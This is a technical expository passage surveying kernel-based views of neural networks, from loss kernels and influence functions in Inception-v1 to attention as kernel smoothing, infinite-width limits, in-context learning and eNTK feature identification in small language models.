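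The main experiment used Inception-v1 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had not trained on. The photographs most similar to a given one usually shared something recognizable with it. For example, the neighbours of a photograph of a fluffy fur coat included fluffy animals. Other groups shared round shapes, lines at a particular angle, a white background or the layout of a cluttered room.

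ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, such as terrier, dog, mammal, animal. A map of the loss kernel showed animals on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Among the animals, dogs were followed by other mammals, including primates, and then by birds. Crustaceans, insects, musical instruments and vehicles had groups of their own.

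Maps of this kind can distort distances, so the numerical comparison is better evidence. For each photograph, the researchers took its 30 nearest neighbours, leaving out any with the same label. They divided how often a neighbour shared a WordNet category with the photograph by how often a random photograph did, and called this ratio the lift. If 12% of all photographs showed dogs and 60% of a terrier's neighbours did, the lift would be 5. The measured lift was above 1 and highest for categories of intermediate breadth. It was also higher for classes deep in the hierarchy, such as particular breeds, than for broader ones.

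Photographs with the same label had to be left out because noise in the last layer's weights makes their losses rise and fall together, whether or not the network has learned anything. The researchers could recover every label from ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network.

The same trained network also gives different kernels depending on γ, with a smaller γ letting the weights move further. At a γ of 100, a photograph's neighbours tended to match its colour. At 1,300, colour mattered much less and the WordNet categories much more.

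One reason to prefer the second is that the kernel hardly changes once γ exceeds roughly 900 to 1,500. But the approximation with H suggests a less interesting explanation for this stability. With the distance penalty included, the divisor for each direction is γ plus 20 times its curvature, so at a γ of 4,000, curvature makes little difference unless it approaches 200. If most directions in Inception-v1 are flatter than that, their divisors are nearly equal and the kernel is close to a plain inner product of loss gradients. The low-loss region would then contribute little, and a much simpler calculation might give a similar map.

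Independent evidence suggests that the similarities are meaningful. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same covariance to find the training images that most influenced Inception-v1's loss on a given photograph. EK-FAC, a standard influence-function method that approximates the curvature instead of sampling weights, picked similar and sometimes identical images. On CIFAR-10, the covariance predicted the results of retraining a small ResNet about as well as EK-FAC and better than TRAK, though it took about five times as long as EK-FAC.

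Agreement with WordNet doesn't show why the network groups two classes. Related animals usually look alike, so a network that responded only to fur, feathers and shells would match much of the hierarchy. A kernel computed from the network's activations might match it too. Adam and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of similarity are related.

### Animals first, then dogs

Adam and colleagues also computed the kernel at several points in training. Apart from a few outliers, the map had no visible structure at initialization. By step 710 animals had begun to separate from things, and by step 1,388 dogs had formed a cluster. Many smaller groups were distinct by step 3,290, and the map had stabilized by step 5,298.

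The architecture of an infinitely wide ConvNet, by contrast, fixes its hierarchy before training, regardless of the labels. The loss kernel depends on the labels. When the researchers trained Inception-v1 with 1,000 wrongly labelled images, those images formed their own cluster. Their losses were more sensitive to changes in the weights, with an average variance of 2.14, compared with 1.11 for the other images. A random mislabelled image had a higher variance than a random correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. This is probably because memorizing an exception requires more precise weights than applying a pattern that many images share.

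A simple model helps explain why broad categories come first. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer linear network to list the properties of a few animals and plants. Such a network learns to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning the first distinction, the covariance between the dog and the sparrow was positive, so training on the dog helped with the sparrow. It turned negative as the network learned to tell mammals from birds, and was most negative when that distinction emerged.

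Retraining without the dog changed the other losses in a similar pattern over time. Lee and colleagues also removed examples for only a short part of training, which had the largest effect when the covariance was at its peak. A kernel computed only at the end of training would miss these reversals. A path kernel, which sums over the whole run, could also hide them because the positive and negative periods may cancel.

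### The same network seen through circuits

The circuits that Olah and colleagues described in Inception-v1 consist of particular neurons and the weights between them. The loss kernel for the same network covers 10,000 photographs in one calculation, but each similarity combines the effects of all the weights, so it doesn't show which filters are responsible.

The fur coat's resemblance to fluffy animals suggests that the network uses the same fur detectors for both. A researcher could test this by finding those neurons, switching them off and checking whether the loss rises for both fur coats and fluffy animals. Adam and colleagues recommend the kernel for this kind of exploration, but stress that it reveals correlation, not causation.

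Adding noise to one part of a network at a time would give at least a rough location. Baker et al. (2026), in *Structural Inference*, do something similar for language models. For each part of the model, they measure how the loss on a given token varies with the overall loss as that part's weights change, and they call the result a susceptibility. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, susceptibilities separated two kinds of attention head (components that move information between tokens). One kind handled common short phrases, and the other continued sequences that had appeared earlier in the text.

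*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) applied this to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a small open language model. Each token received a list of susceptibilities, one for each attention head, and a clustering algorithm grouped tokens with similar lists. This produced 510 groups that a person could describe, such as exponents in formulas, opening brackets in functions, and words that begin a sentence. Half of them matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. The groups also persisted in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper used maps only to illustrate the groups, not to find them.

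Sampling is harder in language models. Kreer and colleagues got sensible pairs of tokens from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, such as "3" and "three", or "She" and the French "elle". But in retraining tests on Pythia-14M, the covariance did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the sampling. In a 2026 conference presentation, they said that the method is currently limited to about 3 billion parameters, and that what it can reveal about a model's internal structure is an open question.

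Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the same kind of sampler, which researchers usually use to estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the data constrain the weights. In Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. A penalty strong enough to prevent this left only random noise around w*, almost unaffected by the data. The study did not cover Inception-v1, but the results there depend on γ, which raises the same concern.

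Ji and colleagues then restricted the samples to weights that preserved the model's predictions, and compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit they had found by intervening on the model. Changes in a component's total curvature between training checkpoints tended to accompany changes in its causal effect, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. They conclude that such measurements cannot by themselves show which computation has changed.

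## Whether the equivalence extends to transformers

Computing the loss kernel requires only a model's weights and losses, so researchers can do it for a transformer as well as for a ConvNet. Most of the other links between networks and kernel machines depend on the type of layer, and transformers have attention layers where ConvNets have convolutions.

### One step of attention

A transformer treats a text as a list of tokens, or an image as a list of patches, and represents each one by a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each token's numbers by three learned matrices, the same for every token, to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns a token's scores into weights by taking the exponential of each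 score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The layer then updates the token with the average of the values under these weights.

Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "its" is (0, 1). (Real models use thousands of numbers per token.) Let the query be twice the second entry, and let the key and the value both be the first entry, so that d is 1. The query for "its" is then 2, which gives a score of 2 with "dog" and 0 with itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The values of "dog" and "its" are 1 and 0, so the output for "its" is 0.88, which means the layer has copied most of the information about the dog to the pronoun.

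A layer usually runs several of these steps side by side, each with its own matrices. Each one is called a head.

### What carries over from the layer-by-layer translation

In a ConvNet, the weight on the left-hand neighbour is part of the filter and stays the same for every image. In the attention example, if a word with a key of 0 replaced "dog", its weight would be 0.5 instead of 0.88, even though the learned matrices stayed the same.

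Some of the correspondences between ConvNets and convolutional kernel networks still hold for transformers. The query, key and value matrices act on every token in the same way, like filters that cover a single position, so they translate into linear kernels. The feed-forward layers between attention layers process each token separately, and with random weights and a ReLU they have the usual arc-cosine kernel.

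The correspondence for pooling fails because a convolutional kernel network averages over neighbouring positions with weights that depend only on distance, whereas attention weights depend on the tokens' content. Softmax also has no counterpart to the arc-cosine formula. The formula is derived from the responses of one filter to two patches, but a softmax weight depends on the scores of all the tokens at once.

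Attention also ignores the order of tokens unless the model has information about their positions. Shuffling the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. A ConvNet's filters, by contrast, have the arrangement of the pixels built in.

A convolution is still a special case of attention. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Cordonnier and colleagues that an attention layer with enough heads can express any convolutional layer. A 3 by 3 filter would need nine heads, each putting all its attention weight on one of the nine positions. The translation would therefore work for heads that always attend to the same relative position, but not for a head that finds the noun a pronoun refers to.

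### Attention as kernel smoothing

One attention step already looks a lot like a kernel machine. For a query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, the output is

Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d).

Statisticians call this form kernel smoothing, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It predicts a label for a new point by averaging the labels of stored points, giving more weight to those most similar to the new point. Here the stored points are the tokens of the current text, and their value vectors serve as the labels.

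Smoothing is simpler than kernel regression because it doesn't fit any weights to the stored points. In the two-point example, the new point had similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to examples with labels 1 and −1. Regression gave a score of 0.8, while smoothing gives (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.33, because it doesn't correct for the overlap between the two examples.

The exponential of an inner product is a proper kernel on vectors. If all the keys have the same length, it gives the same weights as a Gaussian kernel, because exp(q·k) equals exp(−‖q − k‖²/2) times factors that depend only on the two lengths. But attention compares one token's query with another's key, so swapping the tokens can change the result. In the example, the exponential is 7.39 when "its" attends to "dog" but 1 when "dog" attends to "its", because "dog" has a query of 0.

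The similarity is generally asymmetric as a function of two tokens, because it is an inner product of two different feature maps, one for queries and one for keys. A kernel uses the same feature map for both inputs. Setting the query and key matrices equal makes the exponentials symmetric, but softmax then divides each token's exponentials by a different sum, so the final weights in the two directions usually still differ. Many language models also stop tokens from attending to later ones, which sets the weight in one direction to zero.

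The asymmetry in attention is useful because interpreting a pronoun depends more on its noun than the reverse. But it means the representer theorem doesn't apply to attention weights as it does to a kernel machine's weights. Kernel smoothing also describes only a single attention head processing a single text. The head's keys and values come from the layers below and its output goes to the layers above, so a transformer with many layers is not a single kernel smoother.

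### Infinite width and infinitely many heads

The infinite-width theory extends beyond ConvNets. In *Tensor Programs II*, Yang (2020) proved that the tangent kernel of a randomly initialized network approaches a fixed limit for any standard architecture, including those with attention, normalization and recurrent layers. Yang also gave a way to compute the limit for a transformer, and simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192 agreed with the computed limit. The proof covers only the kernel before training. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) covers how such networks behave during training.

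For attention, however, the theorem relies on dividing the scores by d instead of √d. The inner product of two random vectors with d entries is typically about √d, so dividing by √d leaves scores of about 1. Dividing by d leaves scores of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. As d grows, all the scores go to zero, so every token receives the same weight and attention only averages over the tokens. Starting with equal query and key matrices avoids this, but standard transformers don't do that.

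With the usual √d scaling, widening the layer never averages out the randomness in a single head's scores, because a text of ten tokens has 100 scores at any width. Suppose a head puts weight a on one token and 1 − a on another, and the two values are independent with variance 1. The output then has variance a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.5 if the weights are equal and 0.905 if a is 0.95. Since a is random, the output follows a mixture of bell curves of different widths, which is not itself a bell curve. The output's entries also remain dependent on one another because they all share the same a.

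Hron and colleagues proved that this randomness disappears as the number of heads grows. Their simulated layer of width 1,000 was clearly non-Gaussian with one head and close to Gaussian with 100. In the limit, the Gaussian-process kernel between token a of one input and token b of another is

new(a, b) = Σᵢⱼ old(i, j) × E[Aₐᵢ A′ᵦⱼ],

where Aₐᵢ is the weight that token a puts on token i, A′ᵦⱼ is the corresponding weight in the other input, and E is the average over random heads. They derived the tangent kernel too. The formula has the same structure as the convolutional kernel, except that a convolution adds up only the pairs in matching places, whereas attention can give weight to any pair.

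The kernel multiplies the two images' attention weights before averaging over heads, and this order matters. If each head attends to one of three neighbours (left, centre or right) and chooses the same one in both images, averaging the products gives weight only to left with left, centre with centre and right with right, as in a convolution. Averaging the weights in each image before multiplying would count all nine pairs equally. Hron and colleagues proved that attention with √d scaling can in principle reproduce the convolutional kernel in this way, while attention with d scaling cannot.

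The softmax average has no closed form, so the √d kernels omit the softmax and use the scores themselves as weights. Without positional encodings, the layer's output kernel is its input kernel multiplied by a single number for each pair of inputs, so the layer does little that one would recognize as attention.

Their best kernel had one attention layer on top of several convolutional ones, with distances between pixels built in, and reached 80.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best comparable kernel with local pooling instead of attention reached 80.36%. Adding more attention layers didn't help much. On IMDb film reviews, an attention kernel reached 86.09%, compared with 84.98% for a linear classifier on the averaged word vectors. The best networks at the time reached 97.4%.

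*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the limit for a finite number of heads with √d scaling and softmax. In this limit, the scores are Gaussian and independent of the values, and the outputs are Gaussian given the scores. The output distribution is therefore an exact mixture of Gaussians that is easy to simulate. The result applies to one layer before training. Practical models use between 1 and 128 heads, so the limit with infinitely many heads may describe many of them poorly.

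The third sense of equivalence, Domingos's rewriting of a trained network as a sum over its training examples, extends to transformers without new theory because it holds for any differentiable architecture.

### Tests with linearized attention

A tangent kernel can exist for transformers even if real ones never train with it fixed. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, argue that the obstacle is structural. Their attention layer has no softmax and no learned weights, and it runs over the images of the training set, not the tokens of one input. It replaces each image xᵢ with

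Σₖ (xᵢ·xₖ) xₖ,

which adds up all the training images, weighted by their similarity to xᵢ. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network then classifies the results.

This step turns the Gram matrix G of the images into G³. If the largest eigenvalue of G is 10 times the smallest, the ratio becomes 1,000. A wide spread makes the smallest eigenvalues hard to approximate with a network of limited width. Minoza and colleagues derive a width of

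m ≥ 4κ⁶ n log n / ε²,

where κ is the original ratio (over the nonzero eigenvalues), n the number of images and ε the permitted relative error. They measured κ at about 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10. The formula then gives more than 10²⁴ units for MNIST and 10²⁹ for CIFAR-10, while large models have widths in the thousands.

The proof does not support the title, though. It gives an upper bound on the error and derives the width at which this bound becomes small enough. This shows that the width is sufficient, but not that a narrower network would fail, because the actual error could be far below the bound.

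The experiments compared the outputs of trained networks with the predictions of their infinite-width kernels. Smaller numbers mean closer agreement.

| Network and data | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, MNIST | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| With linearized attention, MNIST | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| ReLU network, CIFAR-10 | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| With linearized attention, CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

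The attention model's distance from its kernel grows with width, which is the opposite of what the kernel theory predicts. But on CIFAR-10 the attention model is closer to its kernel than the ReLU network is to its own at every width in the table. When Minoza and colleagues compared the kernels directly, ignoring their overall scale, the attention model did approach its limit as it widened. They trained with Adam, whereas the kernel prediction assumes small steps of plain gradient descent, and this may explain part of the distance.

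Influence functions can be less stable in attention models than in ReLU networks. After small adversarial changes to the training images, 28.9% of the most helpful MNIST examples became harmful in the attention model, compared with 3.3% in the ReLU network. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 19.1% and 3.1%. The gap disappeared when the task was just to tell cars from planes, and adversarial training raised the ReLU network's figure on MNIST to 43.4%, so attention isn't the only cause of unstable scores.

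None of this tests a transformer directly. When the researchers restored the softmax, the model gave almost the same output for every image. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with images of length 1 the scores must lie between −1/28 and 1/28, and one training image can receive at most about 7% more weight than another. A transformer with learned queries and keys can produce much larger differences. The paper also has an argument for learned matrices, but it concerns their starting values and relies partly on experiments.

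### A transformer held near its starting weights

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, obtained a much more favourable result for a model that is closer to a real transformer. It has one layer of softmax attention over tokens, with m heads that each feed a single hidden unit. After τ training steps, the training error is at most about

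D²/√τ + √(D log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m),

ignoring constants. D is roughly the number of entries in each token, n the number of examples and δ the permitted chance of failure. The terms bound the errors from stopping early, from having a limited number of heads, and from treating the network as linear in its weights.

The number of examples, n, appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 5,000 examples to 5 million multiplies log n by 1.8, so the model needs at most about 1.8 times as many heads to keep the second term the same. An earlier analysis that Arda and colleagues cite needed a width proportional to n². The bound also doesn't get worse for longer texts, because softmax weights add up to 1, which limits the size of the gradients.

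However, the training method forces the network to stay in the kernel regime by moving a head's weights back whenever a step would carry them further than about 1/√m from where they started. The theorem also assumes that the kernel can express the target function with a limited norm. The main experiments met both conditions, using 8 to 256 heads and labels from a function built to suit the kernel. The errors fell roughly as 1/√m, as predicted.

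The result shows that a transformer can learn some tasks without leaving the kernel regime, but not that it would stay there without being constrained to. It doesn't contradict the work on linearized attention, since the two papers study very different models and neither measures how far the kernel of a full-size transformer moves in ordinary training.

Some theorists assume that the kernel changes very little during training. In *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, Chiwun Yang (2025) derives how a multilayer transformer's error should fall with computation if the model trains in the kernel regime. After a fast initial phase, the excess error falls in inverse proportion to the seventh root of computation, so halving the error takes 128 times as much computation. Yang acknowledges that the assumption excludes the nonlinear feature learning that other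 theoretical work finds in attention layers.

### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) showed that a kernel machine can do a simple version of this, even though its kernel is fixed and it lacks the flexible features of a transformer.

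Each input contains L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden linear rule, then a new x whose y the machine must predict. Every rule in the training data comes from a limited set, and the test uses rules from outside it. With few training inputs, the kernel machine predicts from the average of the training rules. With more, it comes close to

d/(L + d + 1) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

where d is now the number of entries in x and the average rule is zero. This works on new rules too. If the rule is y = 3x and the prompt has eight examples in which x is 1 or −1, the sum comes to 24x and the prediction is 2.4x, or 80% of the right answer.

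The formula is an attention step without the softmax. The new x acts as the query, the earlier inputs as keys and their labels as values. This function is one of the fixed kernel's many polynomial features, so learning it only requires enough data. Turnbull and Simon note that learning features would make this more efficient.

With still more data, the machine gets worse at new rules. The best strategy on the training data is to identify which known rule a prompt follows, and the kernel gradually learns the more complicated polynomials this requires. Researchers had seen transformers learn to generalize and later lose the ability, and many attributed this to competition between two circuits, but a kernel machine shows the same pattern and has no circuits.

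The theory also predicted that memorization in transformers would depend on statistics of the training rules beyond their average and spread, such as how many extreme values there are. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on 256 rules. When they chose the rules to make the relevant fourth-order statistic zero, the model kept generalizing until the end of training. When they only reduced that statistic, the model memorized later than usual.

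This successfully predicts the transformers' behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are in the kernel regime, because networks that learn features also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The experiments cover only linear rules with Gaussian inputs, and they don't identify which heads carry out the computation.

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a more general equivalence in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. Adapting a model to its context is the same as kernel ridge regression on joint features of the input and context, if the features are fixed, the output layer is linear and the loss is the squared error. A transformer's features normally change during training, so the first condition does not normally hold then.

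### Fine-tuning as a kernel process

The kernel regime is more plausible in fine-tuning, where a model that has already learned useful features needs to change only a little. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi and colleagues (2023) studied whether the tangent kernel of a pretrained language model describes its fine-tuning. They extended the kernel to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks, mostly with few training examples.

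Fine-tuning often behaved like training with a fixed kernel when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model might fill the gap in "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". A pretrained model can nearly do this already, so small changes to its weights are enough.

This kernel comes from the pretrained weights and contains everything the model learned in pretraining. Like the ResNet20 kernel frozen partway through training, it may describe later training well without explaining how the features arose.

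Later results are mixed. Engel and colleagues fitted a kernel machine to a fine-tuned BERT, and it agreed well with the model. But they used the tangent kernel after fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that the kernel had stayed fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom's tests on Gemma-2B suggest that fine-tuning does not keep the kernel fixed. Existing attribution methods, several of which treat the model as linear around its final weights, failed to predict the effect of removing fine-tuning data. They would probably have done better if the kernel had stayed nearly fixed, although their other approximations may also have contributed to the failure.

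### Convolution and kernel tables at the frontier

Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures, so it is hard to say how much convolution those models contain. In published designs, convolution usually appears where images or sound enter the model. A vision transformer, a common kind of image encoder, cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same linear filters to each, which is a convolution whose filters move 16 pixels at a time. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper has two convolutional layers before its transformer. Some language models that combine attention with other kinds of layer, such as Mamba layers, also convolve over a few neighbouring tokens.

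The translation into kernels is exact for the image encoder's first layer, but it reveals almost nothing. A colour patch has 768 numbers. If the layer has at least 768 independent filters, the projection loses no information, and the resulting kernel is the ordinary inner product of the pixels, whatever the filters are. The remaining layers are attention and feed-forward layers.

A full kernel table is also infeasible for pretraining. For 10 trillion training tokens, a table with one entry for every pair of tokens would have 10²⁶ entries. If the model chooses between 100,000 possible next tokens, each entry in the full tangent kernel contains 10 billion numbers.

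Fine-tuning sets are more manageable. The 3.8 million examples that Li and colleagues used with Apertus-70B would need a table of about 14 trillion entries, or 58 terabytes at four bytes each. The gradients would need far more space. Each has 70 billion numbers and takes up 280 gigabytes, so storing one per example uncompressed would take about a million terabytes.

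## Two kernel methods for finding features in language models

Nobody can write out the full kernel table of a large language model, but for some purposes its leading eigenvectors are enough, and a computer can find those without building the table. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, treats these eigenvectors as candidate features of a trained network. A second method, from some of the researchers who developed recursive feature machines, fits a separate kernel machine to the model's internal activity instead of using the network's own kernel. Neither method requires the language model to be a kernel machine.

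### Eigenvectors as candidate features

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the network's gradients on them. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a table, and if the network has one output, each eigenvector of the table has one entry per input. If the inputs are pieces of text and the largest entries all belong to texts whose next word is a noun, the eigenvector may correspond to a feature for upcoming nouns. One can check this by comparing the eigenvector with a list that has a 1 for each text followed by a noun and a 0 for every other text.

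Tsilivis and Kempe had already displayed the eigenvectors of image kernels as pictures, mostly for fixed kernels. Lin computes the kernel after training and compares its eigenvectors with features known from other evidence. The reasoning is that kernel regression with the final eNTK sometimes approximates a trained network well, as Engel and colleagues found for several image classifiers. If it does, and a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the corresponding eigenvectors should hold most of the information the network uses.

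No theorem guarantees this outside the kernel regime, and Lin stresses that the paper's networks are outside it. The theory motivated the method, but the evidence that it works is entirely experimental.

If the network has several outputs, the eNTK has several entries for each pair of inputs, and Lin reduces it to a two-dimensional table in one of two ways. The per-class version uses only one output. The flattened version has a row and a column for each combination of input and output, so two inputs and three outputs give a 6 by 6 table.

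The eNTK is a sum over all the network's parameters. Restricting the sum to one layer gives a layerwise kernel, which helps to locate a feature. For a single output, and a weight matrix that acts once on each input, the chain rule splits the layerwise kernel into two factors:

K(x, x′) = (a(x)·a(x′)) × (g(x)·g(x′)).

Here a(x) is the activity going into the matrix, and g(x) lists how sensitive the network's output is to each number coming out of the matrix. Suppose two inputs produce the activities (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the first factor is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. If the network's output depends only on the matrix's first result for one input and only on its second result for the other, the second factor is 0. The kernel is then also 0, even though the layer responds similarly to the two inputs, because the rest of the network uses the responses differently.

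Principal component analysis uses only the activity, while the eNTK also uses the second factor. In the last layer of most networks, this factor is the same for every input, so the two methods find nearly the same directions there.

For large kernels, Lin uses Lanczos iteration, a numerical method from 1950 that only requires multiplying the table by vectors. Repeated multiplication turns almost any vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The table for the two-point example has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), and multiplying it by each new result gives (1.25, 1) and then (1.75, 1.625). The two entries get closer to each other each time, and in the leading eigenvector they are equal. Lanczos iteration also uses the intermediate vectors, so it finds several eigenvectors after fairly few multiplications. The software that computes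 gradients for training can do each multiplication without storing the gradients.

### Addition modulo 29

The method's cleanest test is on a network whose algorithm is already known. The task is to add two numbers, each from 0 to 28, and give the remainder after division by 29. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which square their inputs, on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed at 0% until about epoch 90, when it jumped to 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

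Gromov had worked out the solution in 2023. Each hidden unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result. Squaring cos A + cos B produces, among other terms, cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), so the hidden layer now contains waves in a + b and a − b. For each possible answer q, the output layer adds up waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − q)/29)

over the frequencies k. If each of the 14 distinct frequencies counts once, the total is 14 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

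The network should therefore have four families of features: waves in a, b, a + b and a − b. Each family has 28 waves, a cosine and a sine for each of 14 frequencies.

The eigenvalues of the eNTK dropped sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th, forming two blocks of 56, each just large enough for two families of 28 waves. The first block of eigenvectors matched the waves in a and b, and the second matched the waves in the sum and the difference. Lin measured each match by summing the squared cosines between the eigenvectors in a block and the waves in a family, so a block that contains a whole family scores 28. The first block scored 27.54 and the second 26.53. In a table of all 841 pairs, 56 random directions would score about 1.9. Networks trained with 19, 23 or 31 in place of 29 also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

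A high score for the first block shows only that its eigenvectors depend on one number at a time, because any function of a alone, once its average is subtracted, is a mixture of the 28 waves in a. If the network had used features such as "a is 3" instead of waves, the score could have been just as high. An earlier version of the paper recovered the individual waves by rotating the eigenvectors within each block towards the smoothest possible functions, but the preference for smooth functions came from the symmetry of the task, not from the kernel.

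The first block was also there before training. Each pair (a, b) is entered as a list of 58 zeros and ones, with one 1 marking a and another marking b. One factor in the first layer's kernel is the inner product of two such lists, and this product is zero unless the two pairs have the same a or the same b. Random weights treat all 29 numbers roughly the same, and waves are the natural eigenvectors of a table with that symmetry. So the block comes from the architecture and the data, like the nested patches in the fixed kernel of a ConvNet.

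Lin suggests that one might therefore have predicted the network's use of waves before training it. For the same reason, a striking block of eigenvectors in a trained network may not result from training at all, so anyone using the method should also compute the kernel of an untrained copy.

The second block is better evidence of learning. It was missing at the start and appeared when the network began to generalize. It contains functions of a + b, which the network has to compute to get the answer. The eigenvectors turned gradually towards these functions, both before and after the jump in accuracy. Lin proposes that such changes could show when a network acquires a particular feature, though here the researcher already knew which feature to look for.

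### A one-layer transformer and a toy model of superposition

Lin then trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition. Transformers tend to solve this task with only a few of the possible frequencies, and the one in the main run used two. A match is more informative here, because two frequencies cannot represent every function of a + b.

For the weight matrix that produces the final output, the top five eigenvectors scored 3.97 out of 4 for waves in the sum at the two frequencies; the fifth direction is needed for a constant. The next four scored 3.92 out of 4 for waves in the separate numbers. Control comparisons for the two groups scored 0.14 and 0.10. In earlier layers, the leading eigenvectors mostly matched waves in the separate numbers, so the layerwise kernels roughly showed where the addition takes place.

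Four further runs showed the same pattern, but often less clearly. One reached only 67% accuracy on new pairs, and its top eigenvectors for the final matrix scored 4.36 out of a possible 8 for waves in the sum. A run with 100% accuracy scored 3.94 out of 4.

However, Lin's formulas show that the kernel for the final matrix is just the inner product of the activity going into it, repeated for each output. The strongest result for the transformer would therefore have been much the same using the activity alone, without gradients.

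The earlier version of the paper also tested the method on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The network compressed 50 numbers, each counted as a feature, into 10 or 40 hidden units and then output a reconstruction of them. The eigenvalues of the flattened kernel fell sharply after the 50th and also at a position matching the number of features that the network reconstructed well.

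The eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one, but only after Lin adjusted how the kernel weights the features. In training, errors on each feature counted 0.8 times as much as errors on the one before. The theory implies that the kernel should have the same weighting, which makes the last feature count about 0.00002 times as much as the first. With this weighting, only the most important features were visible. Raising the weights to the power 0.3 brought out the rest, with the last feature then counting about 0.04 times as much as the first. There is no theoretical reason for 0.3, and someone who did not already know the features would have had trouble choosing it. The network also had a separate output for each feature, and the flattened kernel keeps the outputs apart, which probably made the features easier to find.

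### Parts of speech in Gemma-3-270M

The most realistic test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google with 18 layers. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and looked for grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next. These properties were eight parts of speech, with 128 passages for each, and six finer properties such as past tense or plural. A separate program labelled the words.

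The model chooses between 262,144 possible tokens, so the flattened kernel for these passages has about 268 million rows. The model computes all its outputs from the same 640 numbers, so Lin could use a matrix with 655,360 rows instead and convert its eigenvectors into those of the larger one. Lin used Lanczos iteration to find the top 25 eigenvectors for each layer, using only the weights that carry the result of the feed-forward step back into the main stream of activity. Each eigenvector had 640 numbers per passage, but most of its variation lay along a single pattern, which gave one score per passage.

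For each grammatical property, Lin used half the passages to choose the best of the 450 directions and the other half to test it. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the property gets a higher score than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Lin did the same with the top 25 principal components of each layer's activity. Half of the results follow.

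| Property of the predicted word | eNTK | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Infinitive | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eNTK did better on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person. The median lead was about 0.03. With three other random selections of passages, the eNTK did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 properties. The advantage is fairly consistent but small, and it varies by property.

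Some of the directions are easy to recognize without labels. In the 20 passages that scored highest on one of them, the next word in the story was a noun 19 times. The exception was "Girl", in a story that used "Little Girl" as a name. Another direction picked out passages that needed an infinitive next, such as those ending in "didn't want to" or "decided to".

It isn't clear why the eNTK did better. One possible reason is that all 14 properties describe the word the model is about to produce, and the eNTK takes account of how activity affects the output, while principal components do not. This would help with features tied closely to the next word, but it might not help much with features that matter only later in the text, such as who is speaking. The best directions all came from the later layers, which fits this explanation.

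The two methods also used different activations, since the eNTK depends on the hidden units inside each feed-forward step and the principal components came from the 640 numbers that pass between layers. Some of the eNTK's lead could come from the hidden units being easier to interpret. Running principal component analysis on those units would help test this.

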